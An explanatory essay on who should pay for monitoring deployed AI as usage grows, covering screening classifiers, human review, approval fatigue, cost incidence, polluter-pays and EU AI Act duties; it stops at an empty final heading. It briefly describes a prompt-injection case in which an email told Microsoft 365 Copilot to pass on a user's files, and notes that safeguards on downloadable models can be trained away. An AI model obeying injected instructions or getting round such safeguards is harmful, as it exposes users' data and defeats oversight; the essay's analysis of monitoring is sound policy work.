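# Who should pay for overseeing AI as its use grows

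## What oversight of AI in use consists of, and how fast use is growing

Oversight of AI in use means all checking of an AI system after its release. Software records what the system does and scans the records for trouble, staff look into suspicious cases, and regulators or auditors check on the companies. AI systems hold conversations and take agent actions, which are single steps in the world such as running code, sending a message or making a payment. They now do so much of both that people can look at only a tiny share, so the cost of checking depends heavily on volume.

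The dispute over who should pay often involves two kinds of organisation, developers and deployers. A developer trains a model and usually runs it for others. A deployer is a business or public body that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a hospital that uses a chatbot to book appointments.

Developers also test models before release, but those tests cannot replace checks in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that the tests take place in controlled settings and that a model can respond differently to the same input. They wrote for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, which held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They define monitoring as any kind of measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. Oversight also includes what people do about the measurements.

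### The layers of oversight and what drives their cost

Oversight starts with logging, because reviewers can only check what was recorded. A log holds the requests that reached the model, its answers and any tools it used. Setting up the logging system has a fixed cost, and after that the cost rises with the number of tokens. Tokens are the units in which language models read and write, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one, and developers usually price their services by the token.

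Oversight is harder because logs are fragmented. A developer sees single requests through its API, the interface by which other companies' software calls a model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has no reliable way to link those requests into the longer sessions they belong to, according to its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The deployer may know the whole job, but Rao and colleagues note that activity logs can contain personal data, which the deployer may not legally share without consent.

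Automated screening is software, often another AI model, that examines interactions and marks suspicious ones. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company runs several classifiers alongside a conversation, each looking for one type of violation. The classifiers are Claude models with special instructions or extra training. When one finds a violation, the system can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. Screening costs follow the number of tokens much more closely than logging costs do, because a classifier has to process the text as well as store it. In 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and called the extra processing "moderate".

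Some misuse is visible only across many interactions that each look harmless. Anthropic therefore also summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, which can reveal, for example, an automated propaganda campaign run from one account. The first step still processes the full text, so its cost grows with tokens too, but the second step processes far less text.

Spending on staff begins with human review, and the cost depends on the number of alerts, which are interactions that screening has marked for a closer look. Where misuse is rare, that number depends mostly on the false positive rate, the share of harmless interactions that screening marks as suspicious. At a rate of one in a thousand, a million harmless conversations produce a thousand alerts, and someone has to open each one. A company can reduce the number of alerts by making the screen less sensitive, but it will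 then miss more real cases.

Deployers and users also do a good deal of reviewing, in working time that no one invoices. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls, which are requests a model makes to run a program or otherwise act through other software. It estimates that 73% had a human in the loop in some way, and regards such estimates as upper bounds. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

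Investigation begins when a reviewer confirms that something went wrong or when an outside complaint arrives. Investigators then work out what happened, close accounts, and look for the same pattern elsewhere. At Anthropic, this work includes comparing account activity with outside data and monitoring the forums where attackers gather. The cost depends on the number and complexity of incidents, and on how hard anyone looks for them. Participants in the US workshops complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents.

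Supervision by an outside body, such as a regulator or an independent auditor, adds to the company's own checks. One workshop participant asked Rao and colleagues how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance fails so often. An outside body needs experts, tools and rules before it can inspect its first company, so most of its cost is fixed. The rest probably grows with the number of companies and products it supervises. If traffic doubles and prices don't change, screening every interaction costs roughly twice as much, but the regulator's payroll can stay the same.

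### The growth in volume

The most dramatic figures come from OpenRouter, a router that gives customers one connection to many companies' models and passes each request on. According to its *State of AI, 2026* (2026), the platform processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of 1 December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, about 46 times as many. Agents account for most of the increase, and their share of tokens rose from 19% in December to 79% the following November. The company infers agent use by scoring each customer key (the code that identifies a customer's software) on signals such as how often it uses tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. A key that counts as an agent may still have a person watching over it.

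Google's figures are larger and grow more slowly. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, put the traffic through the company's model APIs at about 22 billion tokens a minute in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. By late October it was nearly 32 billion, as Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported from the next set of results, against 7 billion a year before. That is a rise of about 4.6 times. A week has 10,080 minutes, so it is easy to put the two companies on the same scale:

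| Tokens a week | Late 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The router | 5.4 trillion | 250 trillion | 46 times |
| Google's API | about 100 trillion | about 320 trillion | about 3 times |
| Both together | about 106 trillion | about 570 trillion | about 5 times |

This sum is rough because it may double-count some requests that the router passes on to Google, and it omits traffic sent directly to developers other than Google. Still, a fivefold rise in about a year is probably a better guide to the market than a 46-fold rise.

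OpenRouter started small and gained customers and tasks that would once have gone elsewhere. According to *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, developers are moving easier tasks from expensive models to cheap open ones, and many use routers to do it. Models with downloadable weights accounted for 31% of the platform's tokens in December 2025 and 78% by late November 2026. A task that moves from a direct contract to a router increases the router's total without increasing AI use worldwide. OpenRouter says that it "isn't the whole market". Its rapid growth began earlier. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) had already described a rise on the platform from roughly 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion.

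Tokens are also an imperfect measure of how much agents do, because at each step an agent typically resends its earlier instructions, files and results to the model. If every step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent re-reads everything so far, ten steps take 55,000 tokens (1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000) and a hundred steps take 5.05 million. Ten times as many steps therefore use about 92 times as many tokens. Real traffic fits this pattern. In October the average agent request on the router carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for the average human request, and input made up 99% of agents' tokens. In November agents sent 79% of the tokens but made only 21% of the requests.

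Token counts can also understate the need for oversight, since an instruction to pay a supplier takes very few tokens. Tool calls are a closer measure of what an overseer cares about. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half were for software engineering, where people can often test the result before they rely on it. Anthropic used a Claude model to classify each call from the surrounding text, and it often cannot tell whether an action was real or part of a test. The figures also date from early 2026 or before, when agents made up a much smaller share of traffic.

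Even the smaller counts cover far more than people could read. The router handled 209 billion requests in the year to November 2026. Reading them all at one minute each would take more than 1.9 million people working full time, at 1,800 hours a year.

Spending has grown much more slowly than volume. Between early January and late November, the router's paid tokens grew 52 times but spending on them grew only 8.4 times, because the average price of a token fell by 84%. A screening system that cost 5% of the price of each token in January would have taken about 31% by November if its own cost per token had stayed the same. Screening models get cheaper too, so the increase is probably smaller, but a developer cannot assume that revenue will keep up with the amount of text it has to check.

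### Duty, bill and burden

Arguments about payment often fail to separate who has the legal duty to check, who gets the bill, and who ends up poorer once prices have adjusted. A law could require the hospital with the chatbot to have the conversations screened. The hospital could leave the screening to the developer, which hires a specialist firm and gets the bill. If the developer then charged the hospital more, and the hospital charged its patients more, the patients would end up poorer, though the legal duty is the hospital's. Economists call the question of who ends up poorer because of a charge "incidence".

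Customers can end up paying part of a charge imposed on developers. Suppose competing developers together sell 1,000 subscriptions at $100 a month, and the government charges them $10 a month for each one to pay for supervision. Each extra dollar on the price drives away 10 customers, and each dollar less that developers keep leads them to offer 15 fewer subscriptions. If the price rises by *x* dollars, developers keep 10 − *x* dollars less per subscription. The market settles where the falls in demand and supply are equal, so 10*x* = 15(10 − *x*), which gives *x* = 6. Customers pay $106, developers keep $96, and sales drop to 940. The government collects $9,400 a month from the developers, but customers cover $5,640 of that through the higher price. The 60 customers who gave up the service are also worse off.

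If the $10 bill goes to customers instead, fewer of them want a subscription at a total of $110, so developers cut the price to $96 and customers again pay $106. The split is the same whichever side is billed, because it depends on how much each side responds to price. In this example, customers respond less than developers do, so they bear 15/(15 + 10), or 60%, of the charge.

The result depends on a competitive market and a charge on each sale. A flat yearly fee does not raise the cost of supplying another subscription, so at first it comes mainly out of profits. Free accounts have no price to raise, so a developer would have to recover the money some other way, perhaps by offering less. (Rijo notes that in October 2026 Google limited free users of its Gemini app to a single light model and gave no reason.) Who holds the legal duty also matters regardless of prices, because that party usually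 chooses the screening software, sets its sensitivity and sees the results first.

When a company leaves out checks on its AI, the harm can fall on people who neither sold the service nor bought it, such as a stranger whose medical records its agent leaks. Such harm is an externality, which the buyer and seller tend to ignore because it falls on someone else. Some participants in the US workshops told Rao and colleagues that developers and deployers have too little reason to worry about harm to other people, and that monitoring features need customers who are willing to pay for them. These anonymous remarks are good evidence of how practitioners see their own incentives, but they don't measure how much checking goes undone.

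Some argue that developers should pay for oversight, as part of the cost of selling a model, because they run the systems and profit from every use. Others would charge the deployers and individual users, who decide what the AI does and benefit from its work. A third view is that the public should pay, through general taxes or a levy (a compulsory charge on an industry for its own supervision, which the law already imposes in some fields), because oversight also protects people who never bought or sold the service.

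## The case that developers should pay

The argument for charging developers starts from a rule governments worked out for pollution. In 1972 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its *Guiding Principles concerning International Economic Aspects of Environmental Policies*. A later OECD paper calls this text the first international formulation of the polluter-pays principle. Under this principle, public authorities decide how clean the environment has to be, the polluter pays for the measures needed to meet that standard, and the cost becomes part of the price of the polluter's goods.

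The reasoning is more about prices than blame. A factory that can dump waste in a river for free sells its goods too cheaply, so people buy too many of them, and the factory has no reason to look for a cleaner method. The OECD therefore opposed clean-up subsidies that would significantly distort trade and investment, though it allowed exceptions, particularly in transitional periods. It also accepted that reducing pollution beyond a certain level may not be worth the cost.

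The polluter-pays principle originally covered the costs of preventing and controlling pollution, but not the damage from it. Some later versions cover all environmental costs, and under a later OECD recommendation on accidental pollution, public funds should not pay for the risk of accidents or their consequences. The OECD withdrew the 1972 text in November 2023, but the principle remains in the EU's treaties.

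Requiring AI developers to pay for oversight is like requiring factories to pay for treating their wastewater. A developer that has to pay for screening its agents' actions can no longer undercut a careful rival by leaving other people to bear the harm. It also has a reason to find cheaper ways to screen them, which it would lack if taxpayers paid.

The main difficulty in applying the polluter-pays principle to AI is deciding who the polluter is. The OECD's wording covers goods and services that cause pollution "in production and/or consumption", and when an AI agent leaks medical records, both the developer that trained the model and the deployer that gave it the files are usually involved. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam messages, the fraudster most clearly fits the description. The principle therefore needs a second argument to show why the developer should pay.

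### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the Yale legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the total of two costs, the harm from accidents and the expense of avoiding them. To do this, the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid it most cheaply, even if that party did nothing wrong in the ordinary sense. That party will then compare the cost of prevention with the cost of the harm and choose the smaller.

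Suppose a fault in a model sometimes makes agents email confidential files to strangers. Across 10,000 deployers, the leaks do $50 million of harm a year, or $5,000 per deployer, to the people whose files are leaked, who can do nothing to prevent it. The developer could remove the fault by retraining the model for $3 million. Each deployer could instead install a filter for $1,000, or $10 million in total.

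If the law leaves the loss with the people harmed, nobody acts and the harm stays at $50 million. If deployers have to pay for the harm, each buys a $1,000 filter to avoid paying $5,000, for a total of $10 million. If the developer has to pay, it retrains the model for $3 million.

The economist Ronald Coase had shown in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the choice of who pays would not affect the outcome if bargaining were free. Deployers who faced the bill could pay the developer $300 each to retrain the model, and each would save $700. In practice, someone has to organise 10,000 companies, and each does better if it lets the others pay. Bargains like this often fail, which is why Calabresi's test matters.

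Calabresi also considered cases in which nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is. He argued that the cost should then go to the party that can most easily pay others to act. This considerably strengthens the case that developers should pay, because a developer already has a contract with each of its direct customers. If it had to pay for harm from mistaken payments, for example, it could offer a discount to deployers whose staff approve every payment above $10,000. A deployer that wanted the developer to retrain a model would have far less bargaining power.

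### What developers can see and fix

Whether developers are the cheapest avoiders depends on what they know and what they can change. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that much depends on developers. He writes that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully developers train it and how well they can look inside it.

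Developers can examine a model's internal calculations, which gives them evidence that most customers lack. As a model processes text, each stage of the calculation produces long lists of numbers. Researchers can train a small detector, called a probe, to recognise patterns in those numbers that tend to accompany, say, a disguised request for help with a weapon. A probe requires little extra computation because the model already produces the numbers. A deployer that uses the model through an API normally receives only the answer, so it would have to screen the text with a separate model. Probes still miss things, and nobody can yet read a model's full reasoning from its internal numbers.

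A developer also sees traffic from all its customers. If a fraud ring spreads its work across forty deployers, each may see only a few ordinary requests, while the developer can notice that all forty received nearly the same ones. But its view has gaps, such as the API requests that Anthropic cannot reliably link into sessions. In *Safe beyond sale*, a piece for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Stein and Dunlop (2024) describe who holds what information. Hosts, the companies that run models for others, can know which businesses build on a model. Application makers know more about how people use their products, and evidence of harm often has to come from the people affected. Stein and Dunlop conclude that even developers have "only partial information".

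The developer can fix the cause of a fault, which is its clearest advantage. By retraining a model or changing a safeguard, it can change the service for every customer at once. A deployer that finds the same fault can filter the output, restrict what the agent may do, or stop using it, but the fault remains for everyone else.

Sharing a screen also saves money. Suppose a developer builds one for $20 million and 10,000 customers share it, at $2,000 each. If each customer built its own for $200,000, the total would be $2 billion, a hundred times as much. The shared screen is cheaper if more than 100 customers use it. Adapting it to each customer's business for $10,000 would add $100 million, but the total would still be only 6% of the cost of separate screens.

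These figures cover building the screen but not running it. If processing the text costs $5,000 a year per customer, that adds $50 million a year whether or not customers share the screen. A shared screen would then cost each customer $7,000 in the first year, most of it for processing the text.

A specialist firm could also build one screen and sell it to 10,000 deployers for the same $2,000 each. The savings from sharing therefore justify having few screens, but the argument for a developer's screen has to rest on the developer's access to the model's internals and its power to retrain the model. Sharing a screen also means sharing its blind spots, so a trick that gets past it will work against all 10,000 customers.

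### The duty in EU law

The European Union has already written a version of this view into law. Article 72 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to monitor the system after sale, for as long as it is in use. High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants or assess whether someone can get a loan. The provider must collect data on the system's performance from deployers or other sources, and analyse it to judge whether the system still complies with the Act. It must also write a monitoring plan, and the monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

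The Act does not set up a fund for this work, so the provider has to pay for it and recover what it can through its prices. But the provider under the Act is often not the developer of the underlying model. If a start-up buys access to a large model, builds a recruitment tool on it and sells the tool under its own name, the start-up is the provider and has the Article 72 duty. The model's developer has separate duties. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable models to track and report serious incidents.

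Article 72 requires little of providers yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU has delayed most of its rules for them. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as toys. Systems already on sale by then will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Act is good evidence that legislators find it natural to charge the seller, but it cannot yet show what the monitoring costs or whether it works.

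### Amodei's proposals and who would pay for them

The most prominent recent plan in the United States comes from a developer. Amodei's November 2026 essay, which Stanton (2026) summarised for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, outlines five principles for a federal law. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or government-licensed outside organisations would test the models for risks such as loss of control and help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would work within the companies, with roughly the access of an employee. The last two principles would limit how fast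 AI improves itself and how fast the whole industry advances.

Much of this happens before release, so only part of it is oversight of AI in use. Incident reports and embedded evaluators do cover AI in use, since an evaluator with an employee's access could check whether the company investigates its alerts.

As Stanton reports them, none of the five principles covers who should pay. Anthropic has addressed funding elsewhere. In September 2026, it announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, which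 do not exist yet. Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic, so the arrangement raises doubts about independence as well as cost.

Anthropic had made similar proposals in its June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It wrote that each frontier developer should engage at least one independent evaluator, and that governments and industry should make sure evaluators have funding. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the evaluator would have no financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. But a developer that hired an evaluator in the ordinary way would seem to have a financial tie to it. A common fund filled by developers would help, because they would still be paying but no evaluator would depend on any single developer.

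Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. It also reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has begun to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. So Anthropic accepts that developers should submit to outside checks, and it pays for some of them for now, but it would rather not pay for them directly in the long run. It still says the safety of its models "remains our responsibility", and its plan for funding evaluators would not shift the cost of its own screening to anyone else.

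*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports passages in which Amodei argues that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. He adds that courts should divide responsibility by fault, and that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from claims. This standard is narrower than Calabresi's test. In the example of the leaking files, a developer that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing for the $50 million of harm, even though it could repair the fault for $3 million. A court might decide that leaving such a cheap repair undone was careless, but someone would first have to prove that the developer could have made it. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability alone would not make AI safe. Amodei also warns against trusting self-regulation, since a single careless company can put the public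 at risk.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with suitable computers can use to run it. The developer receives no logs from those copies and cannot screen their output or withdraw them. Users can often remove the safeguards with modest further training. Publishing the weights therefore removes or weakens all three advantages claimed for developers, because users also have the internals, no one sees all the traffic, and a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it.

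This gap is large because such models now handle most of the traffic on OpenRouter. But most people who use one through a router rely on a host that runs it in a data centre, sees every request and earns money from each one. A government that cannot charge the developer for monitoring could require the host to screen the traffic. The host cannot undo the original training, but it can block a request, add a safeguard or stop offering the model. Article 72 works similarly for high-risk uses, because a business that builds a recruitment tool on a downloaded model becomes the tool's provider.

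Developers can help pay for oversight even when they can't monitor how their models are used. EU law makes the producers of fridges and phones help pay for recycling them, years after selling them. A developer could likewise pay for extra testing before it publishes a model's weights, while it can still withhold them, or contribute to the cost of investigating incidents. But fridge makers can add the cost of recycling to their prices, whereas developers often give their weights away and may have no sales through which to recover a charge. A heavy charge could stop them from publishing weights, and researchers and small businesses would lose the benefits.

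That leaves copies on private machines, where the only party left to charge is the user. This gap also makes charges on everyone else less effective. Suppose a job costs $10 on a developer's own service and $10.50 on a downloaded model. A $1 charge for oversight would raise the developer's price to $11, making the downloaded model cheaper. Some customers will move to the version that nobody checks. It is unclear how many, because running a model takes skill and equipment, but a charge on developers probably has to stay small or cover hosts as well.

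### Privacy

A developer that has to pay for oversight, and perhaps for harm that oversight misses, has a reason to read as many users' chats as it can. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and businesses paste in contracts. Stein and Dunlop note that some companies already scan chats to close the accounts of state-backed hackers. They warn that, taken to the extreme, this could resemble the much criticised proposals to scan WhatsApp messages on people's phones, and that governments that scanned chats would limit political freedom.

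Developers can answer that their computers process the text anyway and that automated screening shows staff only the conversations it flags. This helps, but every false alert may expose an innocent conversation, and the flagged conversations will tend to be sensitive ones, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses.

Stein and Dunlop mention several ways to limit the intrusion. One is to monitor only businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries, which would leave ordinary chats alone. Another is to share usage data in a form that hides individuals, as card companies already do when they give anonymised payment data to Britain's statistics office. Both methods would miss some things. Anonymised totals can show that a kind of misuse is growing, but investigators can't use them to identify which accounts to close.

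Privacy is a good reason to limit who reads the text, but a much weaker reason to shift the cost away from developers. A developer could pay for screening software that runs on a hospital's own computers and reports only how many alerts it raised and what the hospital did about them. No patient's words would leave the hospital, though the developer could no longer compare text across customers and the hospital would need staff to handle the alerts.

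### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In an October 2025 post on X, Sacks had similarly accused Anthropic of harming start-ups by stirring up fear and state regulation. On this view, a large developer can welcome an expensive duty because it can afford the cost and its smaller rivals can't. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that preceded the plan, mentions that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation had already led to accusations of regulatory capture.

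Dave Karpf, who does not oppose regulation, distrusts Anthropic for a different reason. Unlike Sacks, who worries that a company will use the state against its competitors, Karpf worries that it will keep the state out of decisions that belong to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with the September essay that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

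Amodei's plan has some protection against both. It would let the government block Anthropic's own releases and leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Sacks could still be right, since a rule that burdens a large company can benefit it overall by burdening rivals more. A $20 million screen is a minor expense for a developer with billions in revenue but could put a start-up out of business, so much depends on whether duties rise with a developer's size.

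The polluter-pays principle offers a better reply, because it separates paying from deciding. In the OECD's version, the polluter pays for measures "decided by public authorities". Developers could pay for the screening, the tests and the evaluators while a public body set the standard, chose the testers and published the results. Capture would still be possible, since companies lobby public bodies and know far more about the technology than those bodies do. But companies would then gain control by influencing whoever writes the rules, and making someone else pay would not prevent that.

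## The case that the businesses and people who use AI should pay

Under the user-pays principle, those who benefit from a service pay for it, as drivers pay a toll to use a bridge. The polluter-pays principle instead assigns costs to those who cause harm. For AI, the user-pays principle would charge the business that deploys the system, or the individual user if no business is involved. A law firm whose AI agent drafts contracts benefits from the time saved, so on this view the firm should also pay for someone to check the drafts.

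Deployers also know things about their own work that a developer can't. A command to delete a folder might clear out old drafts at one company and destroy the only copy of the payroll at another, and the developer may see no difference between the two commands. Deployers decide what the agent is allowed to do. They can let it read the accounts but not change them, or block it from making payments above $500, and either rule leaves less to check later.

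*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of how the EU's AI Act applies to agents, points out that a developer can't fully foresee risks that appear only once someone has connected its model to particular tools. According to All Global News' *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal*, Google went further in 2025, arguing that deployers are better placed than developers to assess risks and monitor a system after release, even when they get the model directly from its developer. Google is itself a developer, so it would save money if governments adopted this view.

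The economic argument is that charging for the checking each use needs gives customers a reason to avoid uses that aren't worth that cost. If a flat subscription covers all the checking, an agent that moves money costs the customer no more than one that tidies notes, although it needs far more checking. A customer who pays for that checking has a reason to let the agent move money only if the saving is large enough to justify it.

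### The cost of checking one task

Suppose an agent saves a company $20 of labour on a job, and an employee's time costs $60 an hour. One ten-minute check at the end costs $10, half the saving. If the agent instead stops for approval thirty times, and each approval takes a minute, the approvals cost $30 and the company is $10 worse off than if it had done the job by hand.

Whether the ten-minute check is worth buying depends on what it prevents. Say that one job in a hundred goes wrong, and that the check catches 80% of the errors before they do any damage. The company's average gain per job is then:

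| Cost of one error | Gain without the check | Gain with the check | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $19 | $9.80 | Use the agent unchecked |
| $2,000 | $0 | $6 | Use the agent and check |
| $10,000 | −$80 | −$10 | Give the job to a person |

In the middle row, for example, errors cost an average of $20 per job without the check and $4 with it, so a $10 check saves the company $20 − $10 − $4 = $6 per job. A company that pays for both its checks and its errors will sort its jobs this way without being told to by a regulator. A developer couldn't sort them for the company, because the developer doesn't know what an error would cost.

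The $20 saving is probably an overestimate, because an employee who stops watching an agent doesn't get all of that time back. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the work of verification moves to other points. Before a task, someone has to decide what the agent may do and which actions need confirmation. While it runs, the system has to keep enough evidence for someone to notice that the agent has gone off course and step in. Afterwards, someone has to check the result and repair any damage. If there is a dispute, the organisation has to preserve the evidence and offer a way to challenge what happened.

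A manager might spend two hours setting spending limits and permissions for an agent that books business travel. At $60 an hour, that costs $120, or $1.20 per trip over a hundred trips. If one trip in fifty leads to an hour's argument with an airline, that adds another $1.20 per trip. A company that compares only the agent's price with a clerk's wages misses both costs and will use agents for some jobs that lose money.

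Shi and DiFranzo would focus human attention just before an action that is hard to reverse, where the system is very uncertain, or where the action affects someone other than the person who gave the order. They don't call for people to approve more steps, because constant requests lead to tired and superficial consent. Timing also matters, since asking for approval after a payment has gone through provides no check on it.

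Deployers may struggle to find out whether a product allows this. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, most of them research papers. Forty clearly described the tools the agent uses to act and 37 clearly described its records, but only six made clear where a check comes before a consequential action, and only two explained how to recover from a bad one. The sample was not representative, one person did most of the classifying, and the systems may have controls that the documents leave out. Still, a buyer relying on documents like these would learn much more about what an agent does than about how to prevent or recover from a bad action.

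### Matching the checks to the risk

A company that can't afford to check everything closely has to choose what to check. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026), an opinion piece for Tech Policy Press, uses the example of a bank whose AI agents take on new clients by verifying identities, fetching credit histories and flagging compliance risks. Keeping and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractically expensive, and real-time screening adds to the cost. When the screening flags a case, a person who knows the field still has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the client.

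They recommend that businesses set the level of monitoring by the risk of each use. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on a loan application. They write that businesses now choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. They also want businesses to log only the meaningful events rather than every step.

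The gain from this can be large. Suppose the bank's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, 500 of them compliance checks, and the bank can pay for 50 hours of review a day. Spread evenly, that is 18 seconds per task, hardly enough to open the file. If the reviewers look only at the compliance checks, they have six minutes for each.

Srikumar and Nguyen say businesses can start this on their own while the industry works out a shared format for logs. That gives deployers a practical reason to act first, but it doesn't settle who should pay in the long run. Srikumar and Nguyen also give no figures on how well such tiers work, and one of their examples shows how a deployer could choose the wrong tier. An attacker could exploit a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by sending an email that instructed it to pass on a user's sensitive files. Many companies would probably have put an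 email-reading assistant in a low tier. Restricting what an agent can reach would limit the damage, but Srikumar and Nguyen point out that restrictions work only against failures that someone has predicted.

### The deployer's duty in EU law

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act makes deployers of high-risk AI systems responsible for part of the oversight of those systems. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

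The deployer pays the staff who oversee the AI and may organise them as it likes, but the provider indicates which human oversight measures are necessary. In the recruitment example, the start-up that sells the tool would specify when a person should review the ranking of applicants, and the employer would pay that person. Banks have less to do, because those that follow EU financial rules on internal governance are treated as having met the monitoring duty.

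Deployers don't have to do any of this yet, because the European Union's 2026 amendments postponed Article 26, along with the other high-risk rules, to December 2027 and August 2028. Older systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. Deployers must already support their staff's understanding of AI, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains, but training an employee costs much less than paying one to oversee a system every day.

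### Approval by habit

Some users already contribute their own attention to oversight, though many contribute very little. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has traditionally asked for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness.

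In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. But *Auto-review*, written by Gomes and McPeak for Cursor, which makes a competing coding agent, also reports that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

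Habit also makes thirty approvals affordable on a $20 job. At two seconds each, they take one minute and cost $1, so the company keeps $19. It also has a record of thirty human decisions, but approvals this quick give it almost no protection.

Defenders of the user-pays view can reply that this is an argument against approving every step, and that users could pay for better kinds of checking. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests to approve single actions. Some plans will be rejected over taste rather than safety, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans. Anthropic's earlier study of agent autonomy also found that experienced users stop approving each step and interrupt more often when something looks wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. The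 increase may be small, since The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the same users don't intervene much more often.

Users could also pay for the automated check, and until August 2026 Claude Code's subscribers did, through the extra tokens it used. Anthropic then stopped charging them for it, so the money now has to come from subscriptions or Anthropic's margin. A subscriber whose agent needs constant checking no longer pays more for it, which removes the price signal that the user-pays argument relies on. Dropping the charge may still have been safer, because charging for each check discourages risky uses only if users can't skip the check. If the check is optional, the charge makes careless use cheaper than careful use, and users do take shortcuts. At some point, 62% of Claude Code's users had either switched off permission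 requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

Some of the cost stays with users in any case. Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Customers who cannot judge a model

A dental practice that uses an agent to answer its email can't test the model or make sense of its logs. Gardhouse and colleagues note that US software companies have sometimes pushed risk management onto their users, and that this can work badly when the people responsible have little practical control. Even where the law is explicit, small firms may not know what it requires. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight and assume that this is enough.

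However, the practice can judge the model's work without being able to judge the model. The receptionist can see that the agent has booked a root canal into a ten-minute slot, and the dentist can refuse it access to patients' records. For other checks, the practice could buy a product whose price includes them. That is reasonable, but it gives up much of the original argument, because the developer or a specialist firm would then choose and run the screening, and the user would only pay for it. Gardhouse and colleagues would also leave some faults, such as a model's tendency to reproduce sensitive training data, to the developer anyway.

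### People outside the bargain

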